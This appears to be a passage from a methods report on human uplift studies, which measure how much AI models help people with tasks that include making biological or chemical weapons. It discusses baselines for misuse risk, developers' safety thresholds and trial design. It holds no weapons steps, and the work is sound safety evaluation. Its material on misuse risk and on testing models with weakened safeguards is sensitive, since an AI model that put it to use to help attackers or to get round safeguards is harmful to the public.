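AI raised the share of people who grew cells by about as many percentage points as it raised the share of questions answered correctly. The ratios are very different, 1.25 for growing cells and 4.16 for answering questions, because more than half of the laboratory control group could grow cells without AI, while the desk control group got almost every question wrong. The laboratory gain is much less certain, but the two results conflict less than the ratios suggest.

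Requiring people to complete three tasks doesn't necessarily explain the null result, because a strict measure can increase the relative benefit of AI. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.25 on each of three independent tasks, it would nearly double the share of people who completed all three. But so few people complete all three that even a doubling is hard to distinguish from chance.

The type of task probably matters more. A model can answer a written question by itself, so a novice can score well just by copying the answer. But participants had to handle the cells themselves, and a video may teach a manual technique better than text does. The models also failed at some work that required no manual skill. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave people wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users requested materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely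 to request the right ones.

Poor use of the models is a less convincing explanation for the contrast, because the desk participants also got less out of the models than the models could do alone. But they still benefited greatly. Safeguards can't explain the contrast, because the laboratory group had models with fewer restrictions, which should have made the AI more useful there.

The time participants had may have affected how much they could achieve with internet search. A novice with 90 minutes and a search engine may never find the right source, while one with eight weeks can watch videos, fail and try again. Across the RAND, OpenAI, desk and laboratory trials, AI's clearest gains came on tasks of six hours or less, and the longer tasks gave null or uncertain results. The trials differ in too many other ways to show that time is the reason. In the laboratory trial, however, half of the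 AI group had grown cells by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45 to reach the same point. If the trial had ended after a month, it would probably have found a larger relative advantage for AI on that task.

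## Which baseline should a judgement about misuse risk use?

The desk study and the laboratory trial both compared AI with internet search, but a developer or regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may need a different comparison. The four main candidates for the baseline are the tools that existed before modern AI, today's internet, AI systems already available, and a human adviser.

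Some invented figures show how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose 74 of every 1,000 people who tried to make a dangerous substance would succeed with a new model.

| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 attempts | New model's 74 as a multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 20 | 3.7 | +54 |
| Today's internet | 30 | 2.5 | +44 |
| Best AI model already available | 57 | 1.3 | +17 |
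| Personal help from an expert | 200 | 0.4 | −126 |

All four comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The gain of 54 is how much attackers' chances have improved since 2021, and the gain of 44 is what the model adds for someone who would otherwise only search. The gain of 17 is what releasing this model would change if the older one stayed available. A model that falls well short of an expert can still more than triple an attacker's chances. A model that matched an expert would be alarming, because so few attackers have an expert's help.

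### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add compared with older technology, closed models or another stated reference point. Developers of open models publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that others can run and modify the models. An open model that gives accurate information about a pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

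Their method has six steps. An analyst names the attack and the attacker's resources, describes the risk that already exists, describes the existing defences, and looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could improve its defences, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. A human uplift study covers only part of this. It can show that AI helps people write more convincing scam emails, for example, but not whether spam filters would still catch them.

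Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed an increased risk by itself, not that the six were wrong. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. The models added considerable risk in creating fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for unskilled people to produce. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible.

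Such judgements can go out of date quickly. The low rating for vulnerability searches rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models.

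### The comparisons that developers use

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline excludes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, keeps the same wording, and OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

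The newer document also uses other baselines. Its lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, without specifying a year for the comparison. Search engines now include AI features, so a model could fit two tiers at once if it were hardly better than today's search but much better than the tools of 2021. OpenAI illustrates the tier with the 2021 baseline by describing help similar to talking directly with a subject expert, which makes a human adviser another baseline.

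OpenAI wrote this document partly to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it evidently considers a 2021 baseline compatible with both. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model "materially" contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The definition doesn't specify a baseline, so it is unclear how to count help that an attacker could have found elsewhere.

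Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and it specifies no date for the baseline. The threshold for novel weapons is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". This second baseline therefore combines a scarce human specialist with the AI tools available at a particular date.

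| Threshold | Who gets the help | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known threats | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, novel threats | An expert | None |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A world-leading specialist, with AI from 2023 |

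OpenAI's threshold for novel threats also covers a model that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

### How a moving baseline drifts

If developers compare each model only with the one before, they can miss a large increase in risk. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 attackers succeed without AI, and that each of five generations of models makes attackers 1.3 times as successful as the previous generation did. The number of successes per 1,000 attackers rises from 20 to 26, 34, 44, 57 and 74. Each increase looks small, but attackers using the last model succeed about 3.7 times as often as attackers without AI.

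Suppose also that a developer adds safeguards whenever a model makes attackers at least 1.5 times as successful as the baseline. No model would ever reach that level if each were compared with its predecessor, but the second generation would reach it, at 1.7 times, if compared with the fixed starting point.

Small steps are also hard to detect. A trial would need about 3,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 57 to 74, but only about 240 in each group for the rise from 20 to 74. The laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. If each trial compared a new model only with the previous one, every trial could therefore find no significant difference even as the risk nearly quadrupled.

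A fixed baseline avoids this drift, but it gets harder to reproduce as AI-written pages fill the web. Researchers also can't make participants forget what they have already learned from AI.

### Help that is already available

The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it attributes to a new model help that people can already get elsewhere. In the example, if anyone can download the fourth-generation model, withholding the fifth prevents 17 successes per 1,000 attempts, not 54. The objection is strongest when the older model is open because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, a developer cannot recall copies that people already have. It is weaker when that model is closed, since its developer could still withdraw it or add safeguards.

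Comparing a model with its rivals can also hide a risk they share. Suppose five companies each offer an equally capable model, and attackers succeed 74 times in 1,000 with any of them. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to another and the figure stays at 74. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds no successful attacks, although attackers would succeed 54 fewer times in 1,000 if none of the five models were available.

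A sensible rule is to include in the baseline only what would remain available whatever the decision-maker did. For a single company, the baseline includes its rivals' models. For a regulator with power over all five companies, it excludes their models but includes open models that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic changed its policy because of this kind of problem. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

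The argument is reasonable, but any company could use it to excuse almost any release. Anthropic therefore requires extra approval when a comparison with other AI systems plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The company also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. The commentator thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report covers both absolute and added risk.

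OpenAI allows a similar exception. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and other companies' models to help decide what safeguards it needs. This seems sensible, because a rival's release can't make a dangerous model count as safe. But several companies could still each relax their safeguards towards those of the least careful one.

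### Why a ratio needs the absolute rates

A report that AI "triples success" could describe a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. Among 1,000 people who try, the first means 20 more successes and the second means 600 more.

A small absolute rise in the success rate can still be serious if many people try or if one success could kill thousands. The expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by that rise. Over 50 attempts, a rise from 1% to 3% would produce one extra success on average, and a rise from 30% to 90% would produce 30.

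AI might also change the number of attempts. If it persuaded twice as many people to try, successes would double even if nobody became better at the task. A human uplift study would not measure this, because researchers recruit the participants and give them the task.

A trial's success rate does not directly give the chance of a successful attack, because researchers use safe substitutes and may supply materials that an attacker would have to obtain in secret. The rates with and without AI also depend on how hard the researchers made the tasks.

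### When extra guidance is not a confound

Real attackers can get training, so researchers might reasonably give participants every advantage an attacker could have. OpenAI takes this approach when testing what its models can do. It approximates what a skilled attacker could get from a model by using the most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use models.

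Whether extra guidance is a confound depends on the conclusion researchers draw. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 people succeed with the internet alone, 80 with laboratory coaching, 40 with AI and 140 with both. Researchers who coach only the AI group will compare 140 with 20. They can correctly report that a coached attacker with this model has a 14% chance of success. But they would be wrong to report that the model makes attackers seven times as likely to succeed, because it doubles the success rate of uncoached people and multiplies that of coached people by 1.75.

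The amount of help also affects how much a result can show.

| | Participants mostly succeed | Participants mostly fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI with extensive coaching | An attacker with both is dangerous, but the coaching may be responsible | Strong evidence that the model is not yet enough |
| AI with little training | Strong evidence of danger, though search alone might also be enough | Weak evidence of safety, because a better-trained attacker might succeed |

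Undertrained participants are a particular problem when a developer has to rule out danger. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show that they hadn't. Under such a policy, finding no clear benefit among people with a few hours of training does little to justify weaker safeguards.

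But the most favourable package has limits as a baseline, because most attackers could not obtain coaching from a virologist who knows the study's tasks in advance. This is why Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to state the attacker's resources at the start.

AI may add the least in the package that produces the most successes. If coaching and AI together produced 90 successes instead of 140, AI would add 10 successes for coached people and 20 for uncoached people. Something similar may have happened in the desk study's long virology exercise, where everyone received the key scientific paper.

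### Novices or trained people?

Critics of novice studies argue that help for people with some scientific training matters more. Trained people know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a model long before a novice can. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would act too late. Some past attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists among its members, and US investigators blamed a government biodefence researcher for the anthrax letters of 2001.

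The usual reply, that there are far more novices, isn't enough to settle the matter. If the same small share of each group wanted to commit mass murder, most would-be attackers would indeed have little training, but the risk also depends on how often each group succeeds. Suppose that 300 novices and 3 trained people attempt an attack, and that AI triples the success rate of both groups.

| | Attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Expected extra successes |
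|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 3 | 5% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Novices, if the task is nearly impossible for them | 300 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| Novices, if the task is slightly easier | 300 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.60 |

The three trained people account for five times as many extra successes as the novices in one case and half as many in the other. The answer depends on success rates that nobody knows, and on whether a successful attack by a trained person would cause more deaths than one by a novice.

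It is also uncertain whether trained people gain more from AI. Biologists with doctorates gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, but the biologists also had a less restricted model. In customer support, AI helped the weakest workers most, because the best already knew what it could tell them. Similarly, AI may help a biologist a great deal if they are missing only one technique, but very little if they can already make a known pathogen.

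Evidence from actual misuse is limited. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, Anthropic found cases in which scientific researchers had used its models to develop such weapons. This supports the view that studies should not focus only on novices. But Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so they can't show how often trained people are responsible.

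Part of the disagreement is about what "novice" means. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree. Some participants in the laboratory trial may have had less training than that, so their failure would be weak evidence about the people the companies' thresholds describe.

The thresholds also differ in both the person and the weapon, pairing people of modest training with known weapons and experts with novel ones. Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. This doesn't show that people of modest training benefited before experts did, because novel weapons are harder to make. Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model can give trained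 people serious help before it reaches the threshold for novel weapons.

OpenAI's tiers leave a similar gap. The lowest tier includes models that reduce barriers for experts, and the highest requires a novel threat or full automation. It is unclear which tier would cover a model that greatly improved an expert's chances of making a known pathogen but was too hard for novices to use.

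## How can a study separate the AI's contribution from the rest?

After choosing a baseline, researchers still have to keep differences in guidance, time and expectations from distorting the comparison. Several designs can help, but each deals with only some confounds, and the most informative one needs far more people than most studies recruit.

### Crossing AI access with guidance

A two-by-two experiment randomly assigns people to get no help, guidance only, AI only, or both. At the insurance company, it would show all four average marks (50, 58, 60 and 72), and therefore the 4-mark interaction.

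A factorial design is efficient if AI and guidance don't change each other's effects. Researchers compare everyone who has AI with everyone who doesn't, then regroup the same people to compare those with and without guidance. According to *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently*, a paper on medical trials, this approach can test two treatments with as many participants as a simple trial needs to test one.

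Measuring the interaction is much harder. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people are in four equal groups, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of AI is its average effect across people with and without guidance. To estimate it, researchers subtract the average score of one half of the sample from that of the other half. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is:

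√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

To estimate the interaction, they subtract the AI's effect without guidance from its effect with guidance. This uses four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample:

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effect. That is enough if the interaction is as large as the main effect. If it is half as large, the standard error has to halve again, which takes 16 times as many people as the main effect requires.

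Gelman treats an interaction half the size of the main effect as a reasonable default, but the ratio can differ. If AI helped only people who had guidance, the interaction would be twice the main effect, and the same sample size would be enough to detect both. How much larger the sample must be also depends on what researchers call the main effect. If they mean the AI's effect on people without guidance, detecting an interaction of the same size takes only twice the sample.

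A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. If it detects one, the estimate will be more than three times too large on average, because only an exaggerated estimate could reach statistical significance in such a small trial.

The table applies this arithmetic to the insurance company. It shows approximately how many handlers are needed for an 80% chance of detecting each difference at the usual 5% threshold, assuming that marks have a standard deviation of 20.

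| Question | Groups | True difference in marks | Handlers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole bundle help? | Neither, both | 22 | 26 |
| Does the chatbot help people who have the guidance? | Guidance only, both | 14 | 64 |
| Does the chatbot help on average, with and without guidance? | All four | 12 | 87 |
| Does the guidance help people who have no chatbot? | Neither, guidance only | 8 | 196 |
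| Does the chatbot help more with guidance than without it? | All four | 4 | 3,136 |

With its 200 handlers, the company could easily show that the bundle works, but measuring the interaction would take more than 15 times as many. This largely explains why such experiments are rare. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* found a similar problem in medicine, where showing that each drug in a combination works can take eight times as many patients as showing that the combination works.

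Most uplift studies are far too small for this. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the revised version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with people who had run or were running them. The median study had 110 participants. A two-by-two experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of about half a standard deviation, but an interaction would have to be more than one standard deviation for the same chance of detection.

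Misuse studies are also difficult because success may be rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a starting point for detecting success that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no successes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group.

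### When fewer groups are enough

Researchers can often separate the effect of AI from the effect of guidance without measuring how the two interact. If the insurance company would give everyone the template anyway, it needs only a control group that gets the same template without the AI, and 64 handlers would be enough. If it is choosing between providing both the AI and the template or neither, 26 handlers would be enough.

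A company could also leave out one of the four groups. In the 2019 working paper *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich showed that researchers who mainly want the separate effect of each treatment can leave out the group that gets both. If the company wants to know how much of a bundle's gain could come from guidance alone, it makes more sense to leave out the AI-only group, much as the school study of printed questions did.

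Running all four groups and then assuming no interaction is riskier. The published version of the paper (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 experiments of this kind from five leading economics journals and found that 19 ignored interactions. More than half of the results from those 19 lost statistical significance once the analysis included the interactions. At the insurance company, ignoring the interaction would put the chatbot's effect at 12 marks, although handlers without guidance would gain only 10 from using it.

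The methods blog Data Colada describes another common mistake, which is to infer an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't. Suppose AI adds 10 marks without guidance and 8 marks with it, and each estimate has a margin of error of 9. Only the first effect is significant, but the two differ by only 2 marks, so the result is no evidence that guidance makes AI less useful.

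### Training everyone first

Google's trial with developers and the laboratory trial with 153 novices both trained all participants before assigning them to groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends considering this approach because a course given only to the AI group may teach biology or chemistry as well as how to use the AI. Training can also make the test of the AI fairer, because participants may not otherwise realise that they can, for example, upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask a chatbot what went wrong.

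The result may not apply to untrained people, though. Control participants who are trained to use a tool and then forbidden to use it may also be tempted to use it secretly.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the reverse design, in which everyone had the AI and only the method varied. All 388 participants were employees of the retailer Gap Inc. and could use Microsoft Copilot. The researchers randomly assigned pairs of employees to follow a structured way of using Copilot together or to work however they liked. Participants then did a task individually. Before this task, the structured group had training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the other group had ordinary training in Copilot's features.

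Everyone had Copilot, so having it can't explain differences between these groups. But the people who got the thought-partner training had also just practised the structured method, so either the training or the practice could explain a difference on the individual task.

### Passing on text that an AI wrote for someone else

A study can isolate the effect of conversing with an AI by having a control group read AI-written text without being able to reply. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used this design to study whether conversations with a language model shift people's values. The control group read an AI-written response but had no box to type in. Both groups saw the same kind of screen with the same label, so both knew they were reading an AI's words.

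*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) varied the format of the exchange and its source independently. Participants either chatted live or read prepared paragraphs, and the other party was either a person or a bot. With 50 people in each of the four groups, the study could detect a main effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, but an interaction between format and source only if it was about 0.8.

If the insurance company gave handlers in the control group the chatbot's comments on a colleague's report, the result would depend on which report it chose. Comments on a report about the same claim might include the right answer, while comments on a report about a different claim would offer only general advice. Comments that don't fit the handlers' own reports could also mislead them, which would make the chatbot look better than it should.

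### Changing the model but not the screen

METR's pilot gave every participant AI and varied the model, so it couldn't compare people with AI to people without it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to no AI. The AI groups all used the same purpose-built website and practised with their model before starting, so neither the website nor the practice can explain differences between models.

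People with any of the models scored 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than people without AI. Each later year of model release was associated with an 8% reduction in working time. Each of the 14 groups had only about 36 people, so Merali estimated a trend across the models instead of comparing them in pairs. However, Merali counted the control group as month zero when measuring release dates. If the trend included that group, the 8% partly reflects the difference between having AI and having none, which a comparison of models should exclude.

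Newer models did not improve the quality of people's work, even though the models' unaided output improved with more computing power. Merali concludes that people settle for work that is good enough. The pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 earned the full bonus and a 6 or 7 earned nothing more.

This design also makes it easier to hide from participants which condition they are in. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students got help with an essay from either a structured tutoring chatbot or a simpler one, and the researchers didn't tell them that the study compared two approaches. Optimism about AI should then be similar in both groups.

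### Having each person work both ways

A study can have the same people work with and without AI, as the desk study did for its written questions. This rules out differences in ability and requires fewer participants. If the correlation between a handler's marks on two reports is 0.5, the insurance company would need about 22 handlers instead of 87 to detect a 12-mark effect, though each would have to write two reports.

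When the same people work both with and without the chatbot, the main risk is that they carry over what they learned from using it. Suppose participants average 60 with the chatbot, 50 without it if they haven't used it yet, and 54 without it if they have. If half of them start with the chatbot, the average without it will be 52, and the measured gain will be 8 instead of 10. Randomizing the order balances the effects of ordinary practice and tiredness, but doesn't remove this bias.

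In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), each participant did the same task three times, unassisted, with paper instructions and with an AI agent, in one of the six possible orders. The tasks included making tea and applying a tourniquet. Somebody who has just read how to apply a tourniquet can hardly set that knowledge aside on the next attempt. Using different tasks of similar difficulty would reduce this carryover.

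The insurance company could combine two designs by randomly giving half its handlers the guidance and having all of them write one report with the chatbot and one without. Nobody would have to unlearn the guidance. With the same correlation of 0.5, measuring the 4-mark interaction would take about 784 handlers, a quarter of the earlier number but still more than the company has.

### Fixed times and blind graders

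Researchers can save each participant's work at set times, such as after 20, 40 and 60 minutes, and grade each version. They can then see whether AI helps people produce better work, the same work sooner, or both. This avoids the bias that comes from adjusting for how long people chose to work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting results both with and without that adjustment.

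Saved drafts also don't show how people would have performed under a shorter deadline. Someone who expects to work for an hour may have only notes after 20 minutes, while someone with a 20-minute deadline would have a finished report. To measure the effect of deadlines, researchers have to assign them at random, as Zhi and colleagues did.

Not telling graders who used AI takes little effort and prevents their opinions of AI from affecting the marks. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying information, shuffling the work and using graders with no other role in the study. Graders may still recognise an AI's style, which researchers can check by asking them to guess who used AI. Blind grading also doesn't control for participants' own expectations or correct a marking scheme that rewards long answers.

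Laboratory staff who observe participants can also influence results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends clear rules on when observers should step in for safety and how they should otherwise interact with participants.

### What practitioners and standards recommend

Paskov and colleagues grouped their 16 interviewees' comments into nine challenges and nine solutions. The table pairs each challenge with some of the solutions, although several solutions apply to more than one challenge.

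| Challenge | Proposed solutions |
|---|---|
| Tasks that cover only some routes to a goal | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Choosing a control condition when AI is everywhere | Agreed conventions for controls and baselines |
| Recruiting the right people | Studying staged product launches; trying out designs on AI agents first |
| Uneven and changing skill with AI | Measuring skill, balancing it across groups or training everyone |
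| Models that change during the study | Access to fixed versions |
| AI help reaching the control group | Monitoring, separating the groups and restricting devices |
| Participants' expectations | Further analysis of the data afterwards |
| Missing details in reports | Advisory boards and restricted access to sensitive details |
| Applying results to later models and users | Most of the above |

Interviewees found control conditions difficult because AI adds to tools people already have. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so even "no AI" needs defining. Interviewees therefore wanted researchers to state both the control condition and the baseline, though the terms are not standard. *Principles and Guidelines* uses "baseline" for information collected about participants before the experiment, such as their skill with AI.

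None of these sources settles which control condition is best. *Principles and Guidelines* lets researchers compare the AI with no tool, an imitation interface with the AI switched off, another tool or normal practice, provided they justify the choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that the usual internet-only control may not represent the right level of existing risk. Paskov and colleagues say the choice depends on the research question and suggest consulting the people who will use the results.

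The sources differ more clearly on expectations. *Principles and Guidelines* treats extra motivation and the novelty of AI as confounds to remove. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether these are confounds or a normal part of using AI. The answer depends on whether a trial is meant to inform a purchase or to isolate what the model can do.

Some of Paskov's interviewees suggested excluding control participants who secretly use AI, but that makes the groups less comparable, just as dropping non-users from the AI group would. *Principles and Guidelines* has a better rule, which is to make an intention-to-treat analysis the main one and estimate the effect of actual use separately. Secret use is also difficult to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends performance bonuses to imitate a determined attacker's motivation, but bonuses give control participants a reason to cheat.

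*Principles and Guidelines* says that testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect, but that holds only if the two are equally large. It also proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05. This would reduce false alarms but require about 70% more people for the same chance of detecting an effect. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would then take nearly 600 people, more than five times the median in Paskov's sample. In misuse research, where missing a danger may be worse than a false alarm, this threshold seems hard to justify.

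These recommendations are provisional. The scored criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover only tests of models alone, and its advice on uplift studies appears in a preliminary appendix based on interviews. Nobody has tested whether following *Principles and Guidelines* produces better research. Only one of Paskov's interviewees worked at an AI company, although AI companies run some of the studies that matter most for decisions about releasing models.

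### What to look for in an uplift report

- What each group received: check for instructions, coaching or a better interface that only the AI group had, and for what the control group could use.
- Hours worked: check whether people had a fixed time or chose when to stop, and how long each group took.
- Training: check who got it, and whether it covered the AI, the task or both.
- Dropout: check how many people left each group, and whether the main result counts them.
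- Contamination: check whether control participants could have used AI, including AI search summaries, and how the researchers monitored this.
- Model version: check which model people used, with which safeguards, and whether it changed during the study.
- Outcome measure: check whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results, and whether graders knew who had used AI.
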